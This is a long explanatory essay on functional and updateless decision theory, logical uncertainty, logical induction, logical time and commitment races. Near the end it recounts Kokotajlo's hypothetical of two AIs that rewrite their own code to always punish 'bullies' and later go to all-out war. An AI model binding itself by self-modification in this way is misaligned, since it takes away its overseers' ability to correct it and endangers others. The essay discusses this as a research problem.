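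A commenter found a version of the objection that seemed to work against updateless decision theory (UDT), at least for humans. In this version, the simulated person also sees a bomb, so someone who sees one can't tell whether they are real or simulated. A selfish person would take Right, because the simulation ends either way and only the real person burns. UDT cannot represent that kind of selfishness, because it ranks whole histories of the world and nothing in a history marks one of the people in it as "me". The commenter did not think this mattered for AI, since there seems to be no reason to build an AI that is selfish in this sense.

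FDT's defenders have continued to discuss the Bomb thought experiment. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that one-boxing must be right in Newcomb's problem if the agent and predictor depend on the same function. Many critics could accept that conditional claim, but some of them doubt that anyone can say when its condition holds.

### When do two systems compute the same function?

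MacAskill illustrated this doubt with two calculators. One is ordinary, and the other, from a foreign country, shows a minus sign wherever the first shows none, and none wherever the first shows one. If the foreigners read the sign as everyone else does, their calculator adds the numbers and negates the sum. If they write positive numbers with a minus sign, it computes the same sum as the first calculator in a different notation. Nothing inside the machine determines which description is correct. If the same is true of a predictor's simulation, there is no fact about whether it runs the agent's algorithm, and FDT has no definite recommendation even in Newcomb's problem.

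Attempts to say which computation a physical system performs often have the opposite problem, because they let almost any complicated system count as performing many computations at once. For example, part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's decision procedure under some translation. The agent would then have to imagine that part of the economy changing along with its choice.

Demski replied that he needed facts about computation anyway, because anyone who thinks that suffering depends on what a brain computes must be able to say what it computes. He agreed that a good account of computation should not imply that the agent's algorithm is running throughout the economy. His reply extends the problem to other parts of philosophy without solving it. But the objection is weakest in the cases that worried MIRI most. On any reasonable reading, two copies of one program on identical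 machines compute the same function, and a programmer's test run of an AI before its release computes the same function as the released AI.

Another of MacAskill's examples matters more than the calculators, because most real predictors don't simulate anyone. Suppose a predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both. She isn't running the agent's algorithm, so an FDT agent's graph would seem to have no arrow from *F* to her forecast, and the agent would seem to take both boxes, as a CDT agent does. MacAskill therefore thought that FDT would recommend two-boxing in most versions of the problem that motivated it. He wrote that without an account of the arrows, FDT was more "a promissory note" than a new decision theory.

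Demski was partly willing to accept the two-boxing. He said that when the predictor's methods are that weak, it is not so clear that one should take only one box. He also gave an example of how a partial link might work, in which perhaps 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children and it influences how they choose. A reader of the tale who imagines choosing differently might have to imagine the other readers choosing differently too, which would slightly shift the predictor's forecast. This is reasonable, but it depends on a judgement about which influences to carry over, which the missing rule was meant to provide.

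### Do FDT agents do better?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly on the grounds that FDT agents get more of what they want. In one of their examples, a blackmailer demands $1,000 and has set up a program that will otherwise publish a secret, costing her and the agent $1,000,000 each. She starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. An agent whose policy is to pay loses $1,000, while one whose policy is to refuse loses, on average, $1,000,000 multiplied by the chance that she wrongly predicts payment, so refusing is the better policy if that chance is below 0.1%. At 0.09%, the FDT agent refuses and loses $900 on average, but it also refuses when she has made that mistake and the program is already running.

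Schwarz thinks it is insane to refuse to pay. In his version, the blackmailer wants $1, paying once ends the matter, and the victim will never face blackmail again. People who refuse to pay seldom receive threats, but that doesn't help someone who has just received one. He admitted that this was not much of an argument, since neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

Schwarz therefore asked what "doing better" means. Agents known to follow FDT face less blackmail, so they may do better over a lifetime. But if a CDT agent and an FDT agent have both received a blackmailer's letter, the CDT agent does better. Schwarz preferred to judge theories by how agents fare across a wide range of problems, regardless of how the problems arose. Yudkowsky and Soares would restrict the comparison to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem.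 They acknowledge that they cannot define fairness exactly. A game that punishes anyone who acts as a particular FDT agent would seems unfair to that agent, even though it punishes only behaviour.

He also described a case where he could see no sense in which FDT agents do better. Someone deciding whether to have children knows that having them would make their life miserable, but would much rather exist miserably than not exist. They have reason to believe that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, they would probably never have been born. So the FDT agent has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent in the same position has none and is happier. A commenter objected that an endless line of such fathers is impossible, since the first had no such reason to have children. Schwarz replied that the example needs only a significant probability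 that the father reasoned this way.

Schwarz noted that one could build agents that resist blackmail and cooperate with their copies by keeping CDT and changing what the agents want. A CDT agent that cares about its twin's prison sentence as much as its own will cooperate, and one proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse to pay a blackmailer. MacAskill made a related suggestion, to use CDT to assess characters as well as acts. Defecting could then be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. These proposals keep much of FDT's appeal and avoid logical counterfactuals. But a CDT agent with kinder values would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz could accept this because such situations hardly ever arise in a world like ours, though they may arise more often for software that people can copy and inspect.

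### How philosophers received it

Schwarz had read the 2017 paper as a referee for a philosophy journal. He recommended major revisions, but the paper had already gone through one round of them and the editors rejected it. He said the paper made a significant point, and that the rejection had little to do with its authors being outsiders. In his report, he complained that the paper was unclearly presented and left out similar proposals by the philosophers David Gauthier and Justin Fisher. He also called its criticisms of CDT and EDT unoriginal, superficial or mistaken.

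A companion paper by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, fared better and was published in the *Journal of Philosophy*. The puzzle in its title also appears in the 2017 paper. Death, who predicts perfectly, tells someone in Damascus that he is coming for them tomorrow. They can stay, or spend $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, and Death will be in whichever city they choose. A CDT agent treats Death's location as independent of its own choice, so it wants to flee when it expects to stay, and to stay when it expects to flee. If offered, for $1, a truly random coin that gives a 50% chance of escaping, it declines, because it already acts as if its chances were at least that good. An FDT agent expects to meet Death in either city, so it stays and saves the $1,000, but it would buy the coin if offered. Schwarz responded that most defenders of CDT deny that CDT gets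 such cases wrong.

The journal article did not win FDT a wide following. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a hostile essay from June 2026, jokes that no academic decision theorists accept it. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves has said that nobody had written up FDT and its relatives with the precision usual in the field, so she could not tell whether they were a real competitor.

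The academic theory closest to functional decision theory is probably cohesive decision theory, which Christopher Meacham described in 2010 and which Yudkowsky and Soares listed among their predecessors. Under it, an agent should do what it would earlier have bound itself to do, and it comes in causal and evidential versions. It therefore covers the updateless part of MIRI's approach but has no counterpart to *F*, the idea that an agent should choose as if it set the output of a function that others may also compute. Philosophers don't seem to discuss it much either, perhaps because Meacham developed it largely in a footnote to an argument about something else.

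Wei Dai, who devised UDT, wrote in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that MIRI had perhaps "mispositioned" FDT as a clear advance. He thought philosophers might have been more interested if MIRI had told them that decision theory was more puzzling than anyone had realised, with a whole set of new open problems instead of one. He was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. Soares recalled in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* that Dai had declined to co-author the 2017 paper, partly because he disliked its reliance on causal-style graphs and hoped for an approach closer to EDT.

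Dai's criticism seems fair, though Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged the gap in the middle of the paper and again at the end. But they also wrote that FDT appeared superior in all fair problems, which invited philosophers to judge it as a finished theory. Bensinger later said that the paper was meant as a first bridge to mainstream philosophy and had left out many interesting details. It had also failed to make clear that FDT could take an evidential form, with no causal-style graph.

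### Who works on it now

No one appears to be developing FDT as a formal theory. Dai has mostly stopped working on decision theory, and Demski has focused on UDT. In his comments on MacAskill's critique, Demski pointed to two simplified models in which an FDT-like choice is fully defined. In one, the agent treats an act as possible according to what it can prove. In the other, a single player chooses a strategy for a whole game in advance. The second model needs no logical counterfactuals, but it doesn't cover games with several players or uncertainty about mathematics, where FDT was supposed to be most useful. When Demski used the best general method MIRI had found for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, he got something closer to EDT.

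The informal debate is much more active. The July 2026 essay that recasts such theories as commitment tries to end the stalemate over Bomb. Everyone agrees that it is useful to bind oneself in advance to refuse blackmail. The essay therefore suggests that a person should commit now, permanently, to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to. Someone who has done this will take Left and burn to death out of loyalty to their past self, without anyone having to call the act rational.

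Many philosophers could probably accept this version, since they already agree that making oneself irrational can be beneficial. But it does not help with the missing graph, because a person still has to know which other agents' behaviour would have changed with theirs to work out what it would have been good to commit to. The essay sets that question aside as a separate issue.

The gap has practical consequences if someone wants an AI to follow FDT. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has published a constitution describing how it wants Claude to think and behave. One view in a LessWrong discussion was that FDT is correct despite its open problems and that its rivals are wrong. A reader replied that this confused FDT with the broader family of theories to which it belongs. As this reader understood it, MIRI was confident that the right theory was somewhere in that family, but regarded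 FDT as one attempt with known faults. The reader argued that telling Claude to do exactly what FDT says could be dangerous, and that it would be better to explain what a good theory should achieve, including the right treatment of copies and predictors, and why that matters.

The reader's more cautious proposal seems better. An instruction to follow FDT would not tell Claude how to construct the graph, so Claude would have to guess which other copies, models or people count as running the same procedure. MacAskill warned in 2019 that the answer to what to program into an AI is messier than CDT, EDT or FDT, because it depends on the AI's surroundings and computing power. Dai treats what is right for people and what to build as separate questions. He is unsure whether he would pay Omega in the counterfactual mugging, but he is more confident that people should build AIs that would.

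## What had updateless decision theory left unsolved by 2024?

When the agent foundations team left MIRI, updateless decision theory (UDT) was nearly fifteen years old and nobody had a version that a computer could run. UDT tells an agent to follow the policy that looked best from its prior, which is clear in a puzzle with one coin and two policies but much less clear when the agent has to work things out as it goes. Vanessa Kosoy said on the AXRP podcast in 2021 that UDT was "never fully mathematically formalized". Dai himself has described it as a relatively promising direction to explore, not as a good decision theory in its own right.

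A UDT agent is supposed to choose its policy without using what it learns later. Much of the difficulty is that an agent with limited computing power learns a great deal just by computing, so it has to decide which of its own calculations to ignore.

### A coin made from a digit of pi

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not yet computed. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) illustrate it with a computer whose output is unknown. If the computer is working out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, a person could find the answer by calculation alone. No amount of thought will reveal the output if it depends on a coin toss that the person didn't see.

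Standard probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about the digit. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the digit is odd. In logic, any statement implies a true one, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is odd. A perfect probabilistic reasoner must then be as sure that the digit is odd as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, before doing any calculation.

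The digit can replace the coin in the counterfactual mugging. Omega asks for $100 if the digit is odd. If it is even, Omega pays $10,000, but only to an agent that would have handed over the $100 had it been odd. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit gives each case a probability of one half, so a policy of paying is worth $4,950, as with the coin. But the agent can calculate the digit before it chooses a policy. If it finds that the digit is odd, every policy that includes paying looks like a certain loss of $100, and it refuses. The agent has still followed UDT's original rule exactly, because it has only done arithmetic and has observed nothing in the world.

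To get the $4,950, the agent would need logical updatelessness, which means acting as it would have chosen to before it worked out the digit. It can't ignore all computation, because it needs some to understand the offer, predict Omega and multiply 0.5 by $10,000. It has to ignore enough to be willing to pay while keeping enough to compare policies, and nobody has found a principled way to choose which computations to ignore.

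The digit also raises the problem of logical counterfactuals, which left functional decision theory without a graph. Unlike the result of a coin toss, a digit of pi could not have been different. Alex Appel, who developed infra-Bayesianism with Kosoy, points out in *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea (4/10)* that there is no objective fact about what one would believe if the digits of pi were different.

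### A market in mathematical claims

An agent betting on digits it has not computed needs sensible probabilities for them. Logical induction was MIRI's best method for assigning them. Garrabrant and his co-authors describe it as a stock market with a share for every mathematical sentence. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so its price serves as a probability. The traders are reasonably fast programs that buy and sell shares while a slow process proves theorems one after another. The market counts as a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

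Suppose the market priced "this digit of pi is a 7" at 30 cents for one far-off digit after another. A trader could sell one share each time, taking in 30 cents and paying out $1 in about a tenth of cases. The average profit would be 20 cents per share, and the total would grow without limit. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so its price has to settle near 10 cents, the right probability for anyone who can't predict the digits. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor learns many other patterns before it can prove them, and that it comes to give its future beliefs more weight than its present ones. They also gave an algorithm for logical induction, but it is far too slow to use, its guarantees hold only in the long run, and it doesn't make decisions.

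Garrabrant wrote in *Universal Inductors* that the most fruitful approach to decision theory seemed to be a logically updateless version of UDT. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017), he explained why he had not managed to build one.

One obstacle is that an agent gets no evidence about acts it never takes. Suppose that in each round an agent can take 5 or 10, for a utility of 0.5 or 1, and chooses the act to which its logical inductor assigns the higher expected utility. A trader that holds most of the money in the inductor's market bets that the agent will get 0.5 if it takes the 5 and nothing if it takes the 10. These bets set the prices, so the agent takes the 5. The bet about the 5 was accurate, and the bet about the 10 is void because the agent didn't take it, so the trader loses nothing and can repeat both bets in every later round. This is the banknote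 mistake from *Embedded Agency*, with a market instead of a search for proofs.

Sam Eisenstat replied that a logical inductor can get this example right if it gives proved statements a probability of 1 and obeys the simplest rules of logic. But he said the interesting problems were those where the agent can't prove the consequences of its actions and has to generalise from experience.

An agent can get that experience by occasionally trying each act at random, and then it learns to take the 10. Garrabrant showed that this method fails when the agent's utility also depends on predictions of what it will do. He changed the utility to (*A* + 100 × *P*) ÷ 1000, where *A* is the number the agent takes and *P* is the market's probability that it will take the 5. An agent that reliably takes the 5 gets about 0.105, and one that reliably takes the 10 gets about 0.01. But the market can't predict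 when the agent will experiment, so *P* stays the same whichever act it tries. The 10 therefore looks better by 0.005 in every experiment, and the agent settles on it. For the same reason, it would learn to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an equally powerful opponent that was trying to imitate it.

The other obstacle is logical updatelessness. Garrabrant gave the agent a bit *b*, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a predictor that is much more powerful than the agent but doesn't know the bit. The utility is now (*A* + *b* × 100 × *Q*) ÷ 1000, where *Q* is the predictor's probability that the agent takes the 5 when *b* is 0. An agent that always takes the 10 gets 0.01. One that takes the 5 when *b* is 0 and the 10 when *b* is 1 gets 0.005 in the first case and 0.11 in the second, or 0.0575 on average. But an agent that knows *b* is 0 gains nothing from the prediction, and one that knows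 *b* is 1 can't change what it would have done if *b* were 0, so it takes the 10 either way.

Garrabrant thought this contrived problem has the same structure as many ordinary ones. People who have no secret sometimes refuse to answer questions, even though refusing hurts them somewhat socially, so that their refusal reveals nothing when they do have one. Poker players do much the same. He also worried that an agent that did not yet know *b* would want to commit to the better policy, which is the same inconsistency that the standard theories show in the ordinary counterfactual mugging.

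A Bayesian agent could solve the problem with UDT by setting aside its evidence, returning to its prior over *b*, and choosing a policy from there. Garrabrant did not know how to do this with a logical inductor, because it has no such prior, only a history of prices. Its early prices are poor because the good traders have not yet had time to grow rich, and its later prices already reflect whatever anyone has proved by then. Universal inductors were an attempt to supply something to return to, but he reported that they did not work for this purpose.

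### An ignorant prior and too many policies

UDT faces a similar trade-off even when mathematics isn't involved. A UDT agent judges policies by the probabilities it had at the start, when it knew least. The LessWrong post *Open-Minded Updatelessness* says in its introduction that UDT "in some senses, does not learn".

UDT can go wrong when an agent's prior includes a small chance that a predictor rewards one way of behaving and punishes any departure from it. If the punishment is severe enough, the agent conforms. Later it may see overwhelming evidence that there is no such predictor. An ordinary agent would then stop conforming, but a UDT agent still counts how its policy would have turned out if the predictor existed, so it conforms forever.

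A better-informed prior makes such traps less likely but loses some of the benefits of being updateless. If the prior already includes the first 100,000 digits of pi, the agent will refuse to pay Omega when the 87,653rd digit is odd. Demski later tried to avoid this tradeoff with an open-minded version of UDT, which lets some of the starting probabilities change.

Even a good prior leaves the agent with far too many policies to compare. Dai's original version, now called UDT1.0, avoided the comparison by choosing only the act for the current situation. But suppose that a predictor pays $10 if the agent would press the left button after heads and also after tails, $5 if it would press the right button after both, and nothing otherwise. An agent that expects to press right after tails does best to press right after heads, so it can get stuck with $5. Dai fixed this in UDT1.1 by choosing the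 whole policy at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy *f* as:

EU(*f*) = the sum, over every possible history *E* of the world, of *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*)

*M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability of that history if the agent follows *f*, and *U*(*E*) is the history's utility. The agent must compute EU for every policy before it can pick one.

Appel, who posts as Diffractor, counted the policies in *UDT1.01*, a series of posts from 2024. If there are |*O*| possible observations and |*A*| possible acts at each of *n* steps, the number of policies is roughly |*A*| raised to the power |*O*|ⁿ. With two observations and two acts, there are 128 policies for three steps, about 2.1 billion for five, and about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ for ten.

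No search method avoids this in general, because for any policy there is a possible world that rewards only that policy. The agent would also need a table of comparable size describing how the world reacts to each policy. In the formula this table is *M*, and the agent has it from the start. UDT1.1 therefore assumes an enormous amount of knowledge about the world without explaining how the agent could have acquired it. Appel thought earlier research had stalled at about this point.

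### Dai's other puzzles

Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) lists seven open problems. One is that commitment races seem to extend to agents who differ only in how much they have computed, and that the most obvious form of logical updatelessness doesn't clearly work. Solving this problem would leave most of the others open.

One unsolved problem concerns indexical values, which refer to "me" or "now". A person about to be copied may care equally about both resulting people, but after the copying each may care only about itself. The original would therefore want to bind the copies to share, and each copy would want to break the agreement. UDT avoids this conflict because, as in the selfish version of Bomb, its preferences can't refer to "me". They may favour one copy over another, but they can't change when the agent discovers which copy it is. People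 seem to have indexical values, so it is unclear what they should do under UDT. Switching to causal decision theory (CDT) doesn't solve the problem, because a CDT agent with such values that could rewrite itself would have a reason to drop both the theory and the values.

A related puzzle is what people should infer from existing at a particular place or time. In the standard example, experimenters put Sleeping Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't remember any earlier awakening. Philosophers disagree about whether, on waking, she should give tails a probability of one half or two thirds.

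UDT requires only the original coin toss and her preferences. Suppose that at each awakening she may take a bet that wins $1 on tails and loses $1.50 on heads. If she cares about her total winnings, always betting is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1.50 = $0.25, so she bets, as if tails had a probability of two thirds. If she cares about her average winnings per awakening, always betting is worth 0.5 × $1 − 0.5 × $1.50 = −$0.25, so she declines, as if the probability were one half. UDT thus turns the dispute about probability into a difference in preferences. Dai asked whether this is right and, if so, where such preferences come from.

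UDT is also less satisfactory when several agents are involved. Suppose 99% of a large population follow UDT and 1% follow CDT. They meet in random pairs for a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and nobody can tell who is who. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. The UDT agents know that nearly all their opponents reason as they do, so they cooperate and get 1.98 on average, compared with 1 if they all defected. But the CDT agents defect and get an average of 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.98.

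This is awkward for anyone who recommends UDT on the grounds that its agents do better. A defender can answer that a UDT agent couldn't get 2.98 by switching, because every agent that reasons the same way would switch too. That seems right, but it relies on knowing how closely the agent's choice is linked to others' choices. The link is obvious among exact copies, but for agents with different code and aims, Dai thought game theory under UDT was generally more confusing than anything CDT agents have to deal with.

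UDT also assumes that an agent can read its own source code and treat these links as mathematical questions. People can't do this, so Dai asked how they should reason about the links.

His last question was whether an agent should judge acts by conditional expectations, as evidential decision theory (EDT) does, or by logical counterfactuals. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argues that the two must agree, because otherwise someone can offer the agent a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. That favours EDT, but the post also treats Troll Bridge, a case in which EDT agents behave foolishly, as a real and worrying problem. In Troll Bridge, a troll will destroy a bridge if the agent crosses it and the agent's logic is inconsistent. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that crossing would lead to disaster, so it never crosses, even if its logic is sound.

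Dai wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had definitively solved any of the seven problems. He had expected academic philosophers to go through the same stages as people on LessWrong, who were excited when UDT seemed to solve many problems at once and then puzzled as new ones appeared. But someone who knew the academic literature told him that decision theories can differ in many ways, and that they saw no special reason to focus on the ones that interested LessWrong. Some of Dai's problems seemed unclear to this person, some seemed misconceived, and some seemed to have obvious answers.

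They did agree that people often confuse three questions: whether it is rational to be updateless, whether people should build updateless AIs, and whether advanced AIs will make themselves updateless anyway. The answers may differ. Sleeping Beauty's preferences matter mainly to the first question, while the size of policy space matters a great deal to anyone who wants to build such an AI.

### The UDT1.01 series

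Appel's series was the most detailed recent attempt to turn UDT into an algorithm. It grew out of an effort to help Demski and others find one that they could prove had good properties. Appel said at the start of the series that the attempt had not quite succeeded.

Appel looked for the best policy only in worlds with a simple structure, where the effect of an act on the probability of the next observation doesn't depend on what the agent would do elsewhere. With two acts, two observations and ten steps, describing an arbitrary world takes more than 10³⁰⁰ numbers, but describing one of these takes only about two million. The total falls to around two thousand if the agent tracks only how each future act affects the utility it expects now. The agent might know from experience, for example, that keeping secrets tends to help, without knowing in exactly which situations.

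Appel also gave up on finding the best policy overall. An agent using UDT1.01 performs whichever act it would gain most by doing slightly more often, given what it expects itself to do in general. In one of Appel's examples, an agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster for a reward of 1. The monster is ready, and wins, with the same probability *p* that the agent fights. The expected utility is −*p*² + 0.5*p* + 0.5, which is highest when *p* is one quarter. The agent fights if it thinks its probability of fighting is below one quarter, and takes the safe reward if it thinks the probability is higher. An agent that predicts itself well therefore ends up fighting about a quarter of the time.

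The series also proposes a way to decide which thoughts to ignore. *UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024) distinguishes plannable observations, for which an agent can choose a response in advance, from unplanned ones, for which it can't or didn't. The results of long calculations are often unplanned, because the agent needs them to choose a policy. Treating them as plannable only adds situations for the policy to cover, and working out that policy takes further calculations.

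Appel proposes that the agent use its current beliefs about how an act will affect the future. For effects on situations that didn't arise, it should use the beliefs of its most recent past self that did not yet know how things would turn out. With the digit of pi, that would seem to be the agent just before it finished the calculation, and that agent would want to pay. The agent can override the earlier self's wishes if much more turns out to be at stake than the earlier self expected.

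This is a better answer than ignoring all computation or ignoring none of it, because the agent keeps what it had learned up to the relevant moment. Appel also proved a limited form of optimality. Whatever mixture of methods an agent uses in a situation, it estimates that adding a little of UDT1.01 would do at least as well as adding a little of anything else.

But the proof needs assumptions that Appel called concerningly strong, and the amount of information the agent must track still grows exponentially with the number of steps. Grouping similar situations would make it manageable, but Appel knew of no principled way to do so. Appel also could not get UDT1.01 to work with a logical inductor supplying its beliefs, the same difficulty Garrabrant had met seven years earlier. Appel planned ten posts and, in the introduction to *UDT1.01*, promised "an algorithm in the eighth post", but the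 list of contents has only five.

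## What is logical time, and who still studies its role in bargaining?

Deciding which calculations to ignore gets harder when a second agent is calculating too. An agent that predicts its rival's action can respond to it, but a rival that foresees this can exploit that response. MIRI's researchers discussed such cases in terms of logical time, an informal ordering of reasoners based on which ones can predict or simulate the others, independent of clock time.

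### An order without a clock

Demski set out the idea in 2018, after he and a few others had coined the phrase on a conference call. In one of his examples, a chess player thinks about moving a bishop, imagines how the game would go, sees that it ends in defeat and moves something else. The imagined game is never played, but the real game depends on its outcome, so the real game is logically later. In the same sense, the predictor in Newcomb's problem can be logically later than the agent even though she fills the boxes first. If she predicts by simulating the agent, how she fills the boxes depends on what the agent would do.

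Demski meant logical time as an aid to intuition and warned readers not to take it too seriously. He said it adds nothing formal to an account of logical counterfactuals, which functional decision theory lacked.

He did give a simple model of it, in which a program proves theorems one after another, starting with those that have the shortest proofs. A fact's place in logical time is the point at which its proof appears. Stronger axioms can make proofs shorter, so a predictor that uses stronger axioms than the agent may finish early. The agent sees this and concludes that nothing it does can affect the prediction, even though someone outside can see that agents who act as if they controlled the prediction do better.

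Logical inductors, the betting markets in mathematical claims, make logical time seem less strange. An inductor that has run for only a short time can often predict a much more powerful agent by generalising from similar agents in similar situations. But it can't be certain without running the whole computation, so the agent's actual decision always adds a little information. Standard game theory has no such ordering. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's, as though each had moved after seeing the other move. Demski left open whether this is a flaw in the theory or a sign that logical time can run in loops.

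### Can a single game count as many?

Demski also claimed that in logical time, all games are repeated games. Before an agent plays, it can examine simpler versions of its situation, including the same game between the same players with less time to think. These simulated games act like earlier rounds, so an agent can play tit-for-tat (cooperate at first, then copy the other player's last move) in a Prisoner's Dilemma that happens only once. If its opponent defects in the simulated rounds, it defects in the real one, which gives the opponent a reason to cooperate throughout.

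However, the folk theorem implies that almost any outcome can be stable in a repeated game, including one in which both players nearly always defect. Repetition also gives each player a reason to teach the other as well as learn, by acting in ways that change what the other does later. Demski said it was hard even to state what pursuing both aims at once would mean.

A reader objected that there are two kinds of repetition. In one, players remember past rounds and can use strategies such as tit-for-tat. In the other, they lack that memory but could still adjust their estimates of what others tend to do, and so learn the best way to play a single game. Demski replied that a player with no memory can't learn anything, and that if learning is allowed, the learning method can itself contain the strategy. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A learner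 could check whether going straight teaches the other driver to swerve, and if so go straight every time. It would then exploit the repetition as fully as any player with a memory, without ever consulting a past round when choosing a move.

That seems to defeat the distinction as the reader drew it. Another reader still thought the idea had some merit, since an agent might calculate its opponent's behaviour while refusing to look at certain parts of it. This is close to logical updatelessness, and it leaves open the same question of which parts to ignore.

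Another difficulty is that two agents may imagine different earlier rounds. Suppose the hitchhiker in the desert has just lied to the driver about paying, and the driver has noticed. Repeating the promise won't help. The hitchhiker has to show that they have since considered what happens to people who lie to this driver and have learned from it. This might be easy if both agents imagined the same history and knew that they did, but nothing guarantees this, and one of them may gain by using a different history.

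MIRI's firmest result about such games does not require deciding who comes first. In 2014 Patrick LaVictoire and others studied programs that read each other's source code before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. One kind of program looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When two such programs play each other, Löb's theorem guarantees that each can find its proof, so both cooperate instead of waiting for each other forever. This holds even if different people wrote the programs in different ways. Neither program cooperates with one that would defect against it.

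The result requires code that others can read and enough computing time to find the proof. It also relies on mutual cooperation being the obvious thing to aim for in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Where several outcomes are possible and each player prefers a different one, the programs would first have to look for proofs about the same outcome.

### The commitment race

Chicken is a game of that kind. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with Alice's first in each cell.

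| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Alice goes straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If Alice throws her steering wheel out of the window and Bob sees it, he can either swerve and get 1 or crash and get 0. He swerves, and Alice gets 4. She gains by being earlier in logical time, because she fixed her behaviour without thinking about Bob, and he then had to respond to it. Bob does worse because he can predict her. But he could have reasoned the same way as Alice, and if both throw out their wheels before looking, they crash and get nothing.

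Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and now forecasts AI progress, named the general problem in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He considered agents who choose only by the expected consequences of their acts and don't care how a situation came about. He called them bullies and cowards because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to any credible threat unless their reputation matters enough. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control those who commit later. "First" here refers to what each agent has learned about the others by the time it commits, and clock time is only a helpful metaphor.

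Deciding whether to commit early is itself a game of Chicken. Suppose Alice must decide before she knows anything about Bob, and let *p* be the probability that he will wait and look. If she commits, she gets 4 if he waits and 0 if he has also committed, for an average of 4*p*. If she waits, she gets 3 if he also waits, assuming both then swerve, and 1 if he has committed, for an average of 1 + 2*p*. Committing is better whenever *p* is above one half. If each thinks the other has a 60% chance of waiting, each expects 2.4 from committing and 2.2 from waiting, so both commit and get 0.

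Kokotajlo's main worry was that this pressure makes agents commit before they have thought enough. As a group they would gain by learning more first, but each gains by committing sooner. In his example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then change their own code to always punish bullies. They have slightly different ideas of a fair division, and each counts any demand for more than it considers fair as bullying. Years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

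Kokotajlo considered the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He answered that an AI could bind itself far more easily than a person, by altering its code, that others could verify the commitment more easily, and that some AIs might be too powerful for anyone to retaliate against. Another objection was that a machine foolish enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other silly arguments and be harmless. He hoped so but did not want to count on it. He recalled that when he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he was now glad that he hadn't been able to bind himself.

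He described his claims as strong but weakly held, and was not certain the problem was big. One later suggestion was that an agent could keep learning about the world in general but put off thinking about anyone who might exploit it. A proposal from a research programme for newcomers to AI safety would make every commitment provisional for a fixed period, after which each party could confirm or withdraw its own depending on what the others had decided. That would help only parties who had already agreed to the procedure, and agents who have never been in contact could not have agreed to it.

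### Soto's argument about updatelessness

An updateless agent doesn't have to swerve just because Bob has thrown out his steering wheel. It can adopt a policy of going straight whatever Bob does, and if Bob foresees this, he has no reason to throw out the wheel. But becoming updateless amounts to making a great many commitments at once, a problem Kokotajlo had already noted.

In February 2024, four months before MIRI announced that the team would leave, Martín Soto developed the point in an argument that grew out of work with Demski. An updateless agent decides in advance which information it will let affect its acts. If Alice lets Bob's commitments affect hers, she can avoid crashing into him, but he gains a reason to commit. Ignoring his commitments removes that reason, but she will crash if he has committed anyway. Each agent has to weigh the value of learning against the value of commitment,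 and how it weighs them depends on its prior.

In Chicken, the trade can go wrong for two agents who both follow the theory perfectly. Suppose Alice thinks there is a probability *s* that Bob is stubborn and will go straight whatever her policy is. Otherwise, he will foresee her policy and choose his best response. If her policy is to yield to a commitment, he goes straight in either case and she gets 1. If her policy is always to go straight, a stubborn Bob crashes into her but a responsive one swerves, so she gets 4 × (1 − *s*) on average. Never yielding is better if *s* is below three quarters. Bob may reason the same way about Alice. If each thinks the other is probably responsive, both decide never to yield, and they crash.

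Alice can't solve this problem with a cleverer rule for deciding which information should count. Bob can exploit a rule that depends on what she learns about him, and a rule that doesn't is just another policy chosen from her prior, which may be wrong about him. Soto knew of no convincing reason to expect most superintelligent AIs to end up with compatible priors or ideas of fairness. He especially worried that an AI might settle its policy early in its development, while its beliefs were still strange.

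He also gave a reason not to assume that sufficiently intelligent agents will find a way out. The difficulty of beating a human at Go is fixed, so a machine can overcome it by becoming more intelligent, but that doesn't help it beat a copy of itself, because the copy improves too. He thought reaching outcomes that waste nothing is more like playing the copy, because more capable agents get better both at cooperating and at taking a little more than their share.

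### How well does the argument stand up?

Yudkowsky objected that updatelessness does not mean refusing to learn or fearing information. To him, learning is reacting to new information as one's past self would have wanted, so an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant. Soto agreed, and admitted that he had sometimes caricatured updateless agents as scared of information to make the point vivid. His argument requires only that an agent decides in advance whether its actions will depend on a given fact, and that it can decide wrongly. Yudkowsky's correction seems right but does not refute that argument.

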